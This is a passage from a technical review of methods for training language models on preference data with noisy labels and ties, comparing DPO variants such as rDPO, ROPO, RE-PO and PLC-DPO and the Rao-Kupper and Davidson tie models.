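| With filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

At both noise levels, the loss contributes about twice as much as filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without injected flips, the loss alone does slightly worse than DPO.

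The filter does find wrong labels. When Llama-2-7B was trained on Reddit summaries with ROPO's loss, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels, compared with about 34% with DPO. The improvement must come from training, which leaves the ROPO model with fewer memorised flips, because both losses fall steadily as the margin grows and so would sort any one model's pairs in the same order. Liang and colleagues instead credit their loss's ability to tell noisy pairs from clean ones. They admit that always filtering out 20% of pairs is a weakness, because it removes good pairs from clean data and leaves many bad ones in very noisy data.

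Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. They trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs. As the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%, accuracy at picking the larger digit fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. Over 100 passes, a network trained with the logistic loss has ample opportunity to memorise wrong labels, whereas language models are usually trained for fewer passes.

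They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, giving rDPO the true injected flip rate. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with reference responses. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Loss | HH-RLHF: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5, 81.8, 79.6 | 60.3, 58.3, 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3, 80.8, 79.7 | 60.2, 56.8, 54.4 |
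| rDPO | 84.4, 81.6, 79.7 | 60.4, 58.1, 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 86.3, 83.6, 81.2 | 62.9, 62.9, 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5, 85.1, 79.7 | 61.2, 62.1, 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8, 84.4, 82.1 | 63.3, 63.5, 60.7 |

When 40% of labels are flipped, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of each lead remains without the added flips, either because the original labels contain errors or because the loss suits the task for some other reason.

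Misprints make some of these baselines hard to interpret. If Nishimori and colleagues' code has the same plus sign as their appendix, their rDPO results are for a rescaled cDPO and aren't good evidence against rDPO. Both they and Liang and colleagues print the cDPO loss with its two weights exchanged, which would train the model to prefer the rejected response. The code in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has the weights in the right order. When no labels were flipped, the exchanged formula would have reversed every label, yet Nishimori and colleagues report a cDPO score almost equal to DPO's, so their code evidently had the right weights. There is no such check for Liang and colleagues. Their cDPO results are often poor, including 76.3% on UltraFeedback where DPO reached 90.6%, and I would not rely on them.

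### When the error rate varies

In practice, the developer has to estimate ε. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's popular training library, describes both cDPO and rDPO and leaves the user to supply a number between 0 and 0.5. The rate at which annotators contradict the majority is too high an estimate, because it includes honest disagreement as well as mistakes. If 75% of judges prefer A in every pair and nobody makes mistakes, a developer who sets ε to 25% gets a corrected preference probability of (0.75 − 0.25)/0.5, or 100%, so rDPO would treat a 75% majority as certainty. Setting ε too low does less damage. If the true flip rate is 20%, a true preference probability of 90% has a margin of 1.05 without correction, 1.39 with ε = 0.1 and 2.20 with the correct value of 0.2.

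Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning ε on held-out data. This is sound as long as all pairs have the same error rate. Uniform flips compress every model's accuracy towards 50% by the same factor, so the model that agrees best with noisy held-out labels is also the most accurate on clean ones. Symmetric losses don't require tuning ε.

A more basic objection is that the error rate differs between pairs. In the experiments above, the researchers flipped labels at random, so the injected errors had the same rate for all pairs by design. The film reviews were even less like ordinary data, because Chowdhury and colleagues had first removed the near-ties. Sun, Wu and colleagues object to treating all pairs alike, and Nishimori and colleagues concede that annotators probably mislabel pairs of similar responses more often.

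If a judge's scores have a random error of s, 36% of labels are wrong for pairs with a true gap of 0.5s, and 8% are wrong for pairs with a gap of 2s. A dataset split evenly between the two has an average error rate of 22%. With that rate, rDPO overcorrects the clear pairs, where the formula gives a probability of 125%, which implies an unlimited margin. It also raises the margin of the near-ties from 0.58 to about 1.1, although developers probably don't want the model to become more certain about the pairs that matter least.

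This objection is weaker for symmetric losses. If the flip rate varies between pairs, the expected loss on each pair is still (1 − 2ε) times the clean loss plus a constant, where ε is that pair's own flip rate. In the example, the clean loss is multiplied by 0.28 for near-ties and 0.84 for clear pairs, so noisier pairs have less influence. Because the pairs are weighted differently, training on noisy labels is no longer exactly equivalent to training on clean ones. But a model flexible enough to fit each pair will still correctly rank any pair with fewer than half its labels flipped.

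These corrections have also improved results without injected flips. Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO beat DPO on real HH-RLHF labels, and Nishimori and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss beat DPO on both of their datasets. Any errors in those labels were presumably not uniform, so the gains are modest evidence that the methods tolerate realistic errors. The evidence is only modest because a different loss can also help for reasons unrelated to noise.

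No such defence works when most annotators make the same error. In the earlier dataset where 60% of annotators chose the long, wrong answer about rice, the overall flip rate was 6%. On those pairs, DPO learns a margin of 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. With ε = 0.06, cDPO reduces this to 0.36, but rDPO increases it to 0.46 because its formula attributes some of the correct labels to random flips. The sigmoid loss pushes the margin towards infinity. Tuning ε on held-out labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same annotators would have made the same mistake there. A correction can reverse such labels only if its error rate can exceed one half for some pairs, which requires the rate to depend on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* introduces a loss with such a rate.

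## Methods that judge the reliability of each pair

Newer methods estimate the reliability of each pair instead of using a single error rate for all of them. DPO-PRO bases this estimate on a preference probability supplied with the data. Most others use the margin of the model being trained, which needs no extra labels but lets the model's own mistakes affect which labels count.

### Training for the worst nearby probability

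*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which needs a soft label q for each pair. This label is the stated probability that judges prefer A to B. Developers can get q by averaging several votes, using the probabilities that a model judge gives to each verdict, or putting two reward scores through the Bradley-Terry formula.

DPO-PRO allows for an error in q. At each step it replaces q with the probability p that gives the current model the highest loss, among all values with

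(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q).

The constant ρ sets the size of the allowed error. The loss is a straight line in p, so the worst value is always at one end of the range. If the model favours A, the worst value is q − c, where c = √(ρq(1 − q)). If it favours B, the worst value is q + c. (Both stop at 0 or 1.) Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the loss for the pair is

q ℓ(m) + (1 − q) ℓ(−m) + c · |m|.

The first two terms are DPO with a soft label, and the third penalises a large margin in either direction. The penalty is largest when q is near 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1, so it mainly affects confident predictions about weak preferences.

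If q = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, then c = 0.155. The worst probability is 44.5% when the model leans towards A, so training lowers the margin, and 75.5% when it leans towards B, so training raises the margin. The margin therefore settles at exactly zero. The same happens for every q within ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ)) of 50%, here from 35% to 65%, so DPO-PRO treats all these weak preferences as ties.

| Stated probability q | DPO's ideal margin | Worst probability, ρ = 0.1 | DPO-PRO's ideal margin |
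|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.445 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.96 | 3.14 |

With one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, q is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels to, say, 0.9 and 0.1, but then c is the same for every pair, so the method does not distinguish between them.

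The DPO-PRO experiments used UltraFeedback prompts with soft labels from a reward model. Noise was simulated by shifting each soft label q as much as random flips at rate α would. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's chosen one.

| Method | No noise | α = 30% | α = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
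| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on this measure, but at 30% both rivals beat it. Its lead at 60% is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from ignoring reversed labels. An α above one half reverses every preference, so at α = 0.6 a true 90% becomes 42%. All the soft labels then lie between 40% and 60%, and at ρ = 0.1 every ideal margin is zero.

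In a second experiment, a model learned to write scoring formulas that decide which mothers in an Indian health programme get a phone call. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and DPO won 55.0%. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. Noise shouldn't nearly double a method's win rate, so I would not put much weight on this result.

### How Dr. DPO differs

DPO-PRO adjusts the preference probability within each pair. Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the labels alone and changes how much each pair counts. Its inventors define the loss for a batch as

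−β′ log( average of exp(−ℓ(m)/β′) ),

where β′ is a new constant. At β′ = 1, this multiplies each pair's usual gradient weight by σ(m), apart from a factor common to the batch. A pair whose label the model strongly contradicts then counts for very little.

Kim and colleagues print the formula without the two minus signs, which reverses its effect. In the earlier example of sums, where the model prefers correct answers by a margin of 3, one flipped label cancels about 20 correct ones under DPO. Under Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, it cancels exactly one, as with the sigmoid loss. Under the printed formula, it would cancel about 400. The printed formula does train for the worst mixture of pairs, but when labels are noisy, that is the mixture with the most mislabeled pairs.

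*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) reports results for both Dr. DPO and a simple weight of σ(m). Their win rates differed by at most 3.3 points across six settings. These results are consistent with the version with minus signs.

### Estimating the chance that a label is right

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needs only ordinary labels. It treats the correctness of each label as unknown and estimates it by expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating the unknowns from the current model and updating the model from those estimates.

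Let η be an annotator's reliability, the probability that one of their labels is right. (It equals 1 − ε.) In the first step, the estimated chance that a particular label is right is

w = η σ(m) / [ η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m) ].

In the second step, training lowers the loss

w ℓ(m) + (1 − w) ℓ(−m)

with w held fixed, and η moves towards the average w of that annotator's labels.

Suppose η is 0.8 and a batch contains four of the annotator's labels, with margins of 3, 3, 1 and −3. The formula gives w = 0.99, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.17, which average 0.76. If each batch moves η a tenth of the way to its average, η falls to 0.796.

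The gradient weight for a label is w − σ(m). For the label with a margin of −3, this is 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12, compared with 0.95 under DPO. For a label with a margin of 3, it is 0.035. One flipped label therefore cancels about 3.4 correct ones, compared with 20 under DPO.

If η is above one half, RE-PO reduces the influence of suspicious labels but never reverses them. In that case w is larger than σ(m) at every margin, so the gradient weight is always positive. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' claim that the loss flips the direction of training towards the true preference when w is close to zero.

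Minimising the exact likelihood loss that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down but didn't test gives the same gradient. RE-PO in effect tests that loss and also learns the error rate. When a dataset doesn't record who gave each label, RE-PO uses a single η for all annotators, so all differences between pairs come from the model's margins.

η is harder to learn than it looks from the formula, because different values can fit the same labels. If 74% of labels favour A, the true preference could be 90% with a fifth of labels flipped, or 74% with none flipped. Only the model's predictions, based on other pairs, can distinguish these cases. Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates find the true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, but the proof assumes that the model's preference probabilities are already correct and not all equal to 50%. They also warn that a badly misaligned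 starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

When they injected random errors, the estimates closely followed the real rates. On MultiPref, which records 227 annotators, most reliabilities were near 1, with a tail of lower ones that they interpret as noisy annotators. However, Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement in that dataset to taste, and someone who consistently likes short answers could end up in the tail without making any mistakes.

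In its own paper, RE-PO improved results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with a fixed set of references. It raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama 3 8B. RE-PO beat the standard version in all eight combinations of four losses and two models, although plain label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. The seven-point gain for Mistral came from the best settings. With other starting values of η or update speeds, the gain was between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

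### Sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further than RE-PO by letting training reverse a label. Their method first standardises the margin:

z = (m − running average of m) / (running standard deviation of m).

It then computes three numbers for each pair,

clean: a₁ · exp(z/τ₁), flipped: a₂ · exp(−z/τ₁), tied: a₃ · exp(−|z|/τ₂),

and divides each by their sum to get three weights. In the main experiments τ₁ is 0.55 and τ₂ is 1.15. The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ are starting weights, whose values the paper omits.

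With equal starting weights, a pair one standard deviation below the average (z = −1) gets values of 0.16 for clean, 6.16 for flipped and 0.42 for tied, which normalize to weights of 2%, 91% and 6%. The clean weight multiplies the ordinary loss ℓ(m), the flipped weight multiplies the reversed loss ℓ(−m), and the tied weight multiplies ℓ(−|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero from either side.

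This corrected loss is then mixed with plain DPO. Its share is

γ · [ (largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3) ]^κ,

where κ is 0.8. The factor γ is zero for the first 7% of training and later rises to 0.85. In the example, the corrected loss ends up with 76% of the total. A pair with three equal weights gets plain DPO.

Because z measures distance from the average, the method can reverse a label that matches the model's own ranking. Suppose the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A pair with a margin of +1 has z = −1 and a flipped weight of 91%. DPO would raise its margin with a weight of 0.27, but PLC-DPO lowers it with a weight of 0.47. Starting weights that favour clean labels would make such cases less common. But even with a nine-to-one ratio in favour of clean labels, every pair more than 0.6 standard deviations below the average would count as more likely flipped than clean.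 If margins are normally distributed, that is 27% of pairs, whatever the real error rate.

This share may be about right for UltraFeedback, where 22.9% of the labels in a held-out sample did not match a separate reward model's rankings. The same share would be far too high for a carefully labelled dataset.

### The 57 comparisons

Cho and colleagues compared six methods with DPO trained on the same data. A reward model judged each method's responses against DPO's, and a score of 50 means the method did no better than DPO. They used three base models, up to seven sets of test prompts, and four training datasets. Among the datasets, HH-Golden takes prompts from HH-RLHF and replaces the chosen responses with better ones, and Nectar and ORPO-mix are relatively clean collections.

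| Training data | Comparisons | PLC-DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | γ-PO | RE-PO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 46.7 |

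(γ-PO, by Sun, Wu and colleagues, gives each pair its own target margin and puts more emphasis on pairs that the model already separates clearly.)

PLC-DPO has the best overall mean, five points ahead of rDPO. It loses to DPO in eight comparisons, all with Qwen2.5-7B, four after training on Nectar and four after training on ORPO-mix. Seven of these scores are between 47.3 and 49.8, and the eighth, on MT-Bench, is 41.2.

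The gains come almost entirely from two datasets. On UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO is only about a point ahead of ROPO. On HH-Golden, rDPO does even better than PLC-DPO, and it ranks second overall only because of that dataset, without which its mean would be 47.1. The chosen responses in HH-Golden are higher quality by design, so few labels should be wrong, and the gains of 24 to 29 points there probably have little to do with correcting labels. It is also unclear which method the rDPO column describes, because the paper's list of baselines cites a study of length bias for rDPO instead of Chowdhury and colleagues.

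The 57 results are not all independent, because each column is based on only ten trained models. Chance differences between training runs are also large. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three random seeds and compared all three models with the first. The average score on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, was 41.3. A model compared with itself scores 50, so the other two must have averaged about 37, which means that changing only the seed lowered DPO's score by about 13 points. PLC-DPO averaged 66.3 on the same test, so its lead there is probably real, but small differences in single comparisons mean little.

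PLC-DPO's lead also shrank under a different judge. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on UltraFeedback, its win rate on Vicuna was 76.9% when the reward model was the judge and 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts judged by Claude, PLC-DPO and ROPO were nearly equal, at 56.8% and 56.5%.

### Does it recognise ties?

To test the tied category, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and randomly labelled one response in each pair as "chosen". PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%. RE-PO's rose from 46.8% to 51.6%.

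PLC-DPO therefore copes well with ties, but its tied category seems to contribute little. When a model trained on the original data sorted the 30% set, the added ties got an average tied weight of 9.4%, compared with 8.4% for the other pairs. The flipped weight differed more, at 19.4% for the added ties and 12.7% for the other pairs, but the added ties still had a clean weight of 71%. In another experiment, removing the tied category lowered performance by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.4 for the flipped category. PLC-DPO probably copes with ties because randomly labelled ties mostly cancel one another out, with some help from the flipped weight.

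A comparison with human disagreement gave a similar result. On 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, the average tied weight was 8.1% where annotators were unanimous, 9.0% where they were split, and 10.0% where most called a tie. The averages rise in the expected order, and with so many pairs the differences are statistically clear, but they are too small to change how training treats a pair.

### Can a model grade its own labels?

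Margins can help identify wrong labels only after the model has learned from other pairs. A strongly negative margin then means that a label conflicts with what the model has learned from similar pairs. This is good evidence of a mistake if the other labels are mostly right, but if they share a bias, the method will flag correct labels as wrong.

In the rice dataset, with η at its true average of 0.94, RE-PO learns the same margin as rDPO, 0.46 in favour of the long, wrong answer. It gives the wrong labels a 96% chance of being right and the correct labels a 91% chance. This self-confirmation is mild because RE-PO can only weaken a label.

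PLC-DPO is more exposed to this problem. In the example with a margin of +1, training lowers the margin, which puts the pair further below the average and raises its flipped weight. At two standard deviations below the average, the flipped weight is 99%. Similar pairs may pull the margin back up, but an unusual pair has few of them. A label that corrects a common misconception could therefore end up with most of its weight flipped.

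Cho and colleagues acknowledge the danger and use several safeguards against it. The warm-up delays corrections until the margins are informative, and the confidence term limits them where the three weights are close. The reference model stays frozen throughout training. Each step also treats the weights as constants, so the model can't lower its loss within that step by changing how it classifies a pair.

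They tested these safeguards with 20% of labels flipped. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flipped weight than a randomly chosen unmodified pair 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left this figure almost unchanged, at 73.4%, and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of all correction. Early mistakes therefore don't seem to decide the outcome when label errors are random.

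Another table in the same paper is much less reassuring. It reports the same measure for what Cho and colleagues call hard-pair corruption:

| Labels flipped | Flipped weight, flipped pairs | Flipped weight, other pairs | Flipped pair ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4% | 27.5% | 29.3% |
| 10% | 17.9% | 35.4% | 36.8% |
| 20% | 40.1% | 42.1% | 49.3% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 43.4% | 59.2% |

At the lower rates, the method tended to rate the untouched labels as less reliable than those the researchers had flipped. Some untouched labels are also wrong, but that alone would explain a fall towards 50% in the last column, not a fall to 29%. The paper doesn't define a hard pair or explain why the result at 20% is 49.3% in one test and 73.1% in the other. If "hard" means that the responses are difficult to tell apart, the method fails on the pairs that annotators are most likely to mislabel.

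A check against a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave better results. On 8,000 unmodified UltraFeedback pairs, the flipped weight was higher 77.9% of the time for a pair whose label conflicted with Skywork's ranking. This agreement shows that PLC-DPO isn't just reinforcing random early errors. But Skywork is also the judge in the 57 comparisons, so if PLC-DPO picks up a bias that Skywork has, both the check and the main results would look better than they should.

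The meta-reweighting method of Qu and colleagues uses a small second network to set each pair's weight. It trains that network to keep the language model's preferences stable when a program translates the prompt into Chinese and back. On Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.33 for flipped labels and 0.72 for unflipped ones. But on HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the averages were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.52. Stability is also a weak test of correctness, since a model that always prefers the longer response will pass it.

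DPO-PRO avoids the circularity because q comes from outside the model, but it depends on whoever supplies q. If a biased judge assigns 99% to the long, wrong answer about rice, DPO-PRO applies almost no penalty.

None of these papers injects an error that most annotators would share, such as a preference for longer responses, so their tests with added label flips can't settle the most serious form of the objection.

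### Why the papers rank the methods differently

Two of the papers compare rDPO and Dr. DPO with plain DPO after flipping 30% of the labels at random. The table gives win rates against DPO, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | Nectar | ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 70.7 | 66.3 | 48.1 | 41.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 75.9 | 72.0 | 54.3 | 51.9 |
| Meta-reweighting | 76.3 | 80.4 | – | – |
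| RE-PO | – | – | 55.1 | 49.8 |
| ROPO | – | – | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | – | – | 72.3 | 69.5 |

The first two columns come from Qu and colleagues and the last two from Cho and colleagues. rDPO and Dr. DPO both beat DPO easily in Qu and colleagues' results, but in Cho and colleagues' results rDPO loses to DPO and Dr. DPO barely beats it. Each paper's own method ranks first in both of its columns.

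RE-PO shows the same pattern. It beat DPO in every comparison in its own paper, by Cao and colleagues, but fell below DPO in 17 of the 28 comparisons that Cho and colleagues ran with Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of model family doesn't fully explain this, because in the same experiments RE-PO also averaged only 51.2 on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B and 48.9 with Mistral-7B, the two families that Cao and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions and trained on responses that resembled the models' own, whereas Cho and colleagues started from more lightly trained versions.

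The scale of the margins may also matter. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.01, so a change of 50 in the difference between log-probabilities gives a margin of only 0.5. When margins are that small, w is close to η for every label, so RE-PO can't distinguish good labels from bad ones and behaves like cDPO. In their results for Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, the two perform about equally badly, with averages of 44.0 for RE-PO and 45.5 for cDPO. PLC-DPO divides by the standard deviation of the margins, which avoids this problem. A larger β might have given RE-PO a fairer test.

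When no labels were deliberately flipped, rDPO did worse than DPO on UltraFeedback or data derived from it in experiments by Liang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Cho and colleagues. ROPO does well when many labels are wrong, both in its own paper and in PLC-DPO's. But on Nectar with Qwen2.5-7B, ROPO's win rate against DPO, averaged over three test sets, was 69.3% with 30% of labels flipped and 25.9% with none flipped. A developer who doesn't know a dataset's error rate could therefore gain or lose a lot by choosing ROPO. PLC-DPO did about as well as DPO on the same data with no labels flipped.

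## Ties and degrees of preference as labels

RE-PO, PLC-DPO and similar methods try to identify which one-bit labels to trust after the labels have been collected. Developers can instead collect labels with more than one bit of information. Annotators could mark a tie, report how much better the winner is, or rank several responses and leave some pairs unranked. The Bradley-Terry formula gives probabilities only for wins and losses, so each of these label types needs its own probability model.

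### Two models of a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties decades before anyone trained a chatbot. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned that a judge's perception may be too blunt to register a small difference. In their model, the judge perceives the gap between two responses plus a random logistic error, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α. (This is a noisy version of a semiorder.) Write Δ for r(A) − r(B). Then

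P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α), P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α),

and ties take up the rest. With ν = e^α, the tie probability works out as (ν² − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins).

Roger Davidson started from a different principle in 1970. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of A winning against B winning to equal the ratio of their strengths, e^Δ, and the Rao-Kupper model violates it. Davidson kept the axiom and added that the tie probability should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. As Chen and colleagues write the result,

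P(A wins) = e^(Δ/2) / D, P(B wins) = e^(−Δ/2) / D, P(tie) = 2ν / D,

where D = e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν. The constant ν again controls how common ties are, but on a different scale. Some texts, including *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), leave out the 2, so their ν is twice as large for the same tie rate.

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. At a true gap of 1, the two models then predict:

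| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |

### What happens to the gap without the ties

Most preference datasets contain no ties, either because annotators had to pick a winner or because the developer dropped the tied pairs. Suppose first that annotators who see a tie pick at random. Under Davidson's model, A's share of the labels becomes the 38.7% it wins outright plus half of the 47.0% that are ties, or 62.2%, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 0.50. Under Rao-Kupper, the share is 68.3% and the fitted gap is 0.77. Under both models, random choices make the preference look weaker than it is.

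Dropping the ties doesn't change the fitted gap under Davidson's model. The ratio of A's wins to B's is still e^Δ, so the gap is exactly 1.00. Under Rao-Kupper it is 1.47, because only pairs in which the judge perceived a large difference remain, and these differences are more often in the right direction. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the contrast more generally. Davidson's model separates the decision to call a tie from the choice of a winner, while in Rao-Kupper the threshold affects both, so the direction of a decisive verdict no longer follows the logistic curve.

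| True gap | Davidson: ties | Split at random | Dropped | Rao-Kupper: ties | Split at random | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 42% | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 39% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 25% | 1.61 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 21% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5% | 3.51 | 5.05 |

The order of the two responses survives in every cell, so the distortion matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N.

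The distortion is smaller when ties are rarer. Let t be the chance that two equally good responses tie. Under the Davidson model, splitting ties multiplies small gaps by 1 − t, and dropping ties leaves them unchanged. Under the Rao-Kupper model, splitting multiplies small gaps by 1 − t², and dropping multiplies them by 1 + t. Lee's median tie rate for closely matched models on Chatbot Arena was 21%. If that is a fair guide to t, splitting would multiply small gaps by 0.79 under Davidson and 0.96 under Rao-Kupper, and dropping would multiply them by 1.21 under Rao-Kupper.

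A developer with several votes on each pair could check which model fits. Davidson's model implies that the squared tie rate, divided by the product of the two responses' win rates, is the same for all pairs. The Rao-Kupper model implies the same for the tie rate without squaring.

### A correction that works backwards

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the effect of random splitting under Rao-Kupper. Their formula for the fitted gap is

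Δ + log[ (2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−Δ)) ].

At Δ = 1 and ν = 3 it gives the 0.77 above. They also prove that the gap never shrinks by more than log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.51 at ν = 3. This limit depends on their choice of model. Under Davidson's model, splitting ties halves every gap at ν = 1, so a gap of 6 shrinks to 3. Large gaps also shrink by about half at any other ν.

The paper's remedy for datasets without ties appears to make the bias worse. At each step, the algorithm takes the model's current margin, uses the formula to find the true gap that would have shrunk to that margin, and puts this larger number into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training fits the larger number to the labels, so the margin itself ends up too small. With ν = 3, a true gap of 1 would produce a margin of 0.58, compared with 0.77 without the remedy. Applying the formula in the other direction, to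 shrink the margin before it enters the loss, would recover the true gap of 1.

Test results nevertheless improved. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model rose from 53.3% with plain DPO to 60.4% with the correction at ν = 5. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained the same way won 55.8% of decisive comparisons against DPO when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2 was. If the algorithm is as described, better-measured gaps can't explain the improvement. The setting is also hard to reconcile with the data. At ν = 5, equally good responses would tie two thirds of the time, but when Liu and colleagues had the two judge models check more than 160,000 pairs for ties, Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as equally good and Qwen2 labelled 3,553.

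They used these ties to compare DPO with a version that has a Rao-Kupper loss for ties. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training set grew, and won clearly when the set contained only ties. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that ties improve the learned reward. The last result has a simpler explanation. Every margin is zero at the start of training, which is where the tie loss is lowest, so training only on ties should have left the tie-aware model almost identical to the reference model. Its win therefore means that DPO made the reference model worse by training on arbitrary winners.

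### DPO with a loss for ties

Chen and colleagues (preprint 2024, NeurIPS 2025) use both tie models in DPO, replacing Δ with the DPO margin m. The loss for each pair is minus the log-probability of its label, whether that is a win or a tie. They call the two versions DPO-RK and DPO-D.

On clear pairs, DPO-RK is ordinary DPO with the margin reduced by α. The gradient weight is σ(α − m), which is 0.75 at the start of training, compared with 0.50 for DPO. On ties, both versions move the margin towards zero, the ideal margin for a tie, and DPO-RK does so more strongly.

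When ν = 1, DPO-D's probability of a win simplifies to σ(m/2)², and its probability of a tie to 2σ(m/2)σ(−m/2). The loss is then the same, up to a constant, as that of plain DPO with half the β on a dataset that contains every clear pair twice and every tied pair once with each response as the winner. A developer could therefore train this version of DPO-D with ordinary DPO code. Once β is tuned, its only difference from plain DPO on the same pairs is that each tie has both possible labels instead of one.

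Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on translation and summarisation. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a human reference. The best and worst versions formed the clear pair. The two different versions with the closest scores formed the tied pair, and for plain DPO the higher-scoring one counted as the winner. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a DPO model on all the human-labelled pairs. For each post, they treated the pair with the smallest margin under that model as tied, which gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

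For Chinese–English translation, the table gives each method's best BLEURT score and the lowest KL divergence from the reference model at which the method reached it. It leaves out one DPO run whose long, repetitive translations inflated its BLEURT score. The last column gives win rates against human-written summaries for models with a KL divergence of about 6 to 8.

| Training | Best BLEURT | Divergence | Summary win rate |
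|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% (divergence 0) |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 59.0% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 57.8% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 65.6% |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 64.8% |

Adding ties reduced quality with plain DPO but not with the tie-aware losses, which kept the model even closer to the reference. On summaries, the tie-aware losses did better only when the model stayed near the reference. With no limit on divergence, DPO on clear pairs and DPO-D both reached a win rate of 71.5%, while DPO-RK reached 68.0%. Each win rate comes from 256 summaries, so its standard error is about three points.

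A larger β might have narrowed the gap in divergence. For Chinese–English, plain DPO's divergence was still falling, with no loss of quality, at β = 1.55, the largest value Chen and colleagues tried.

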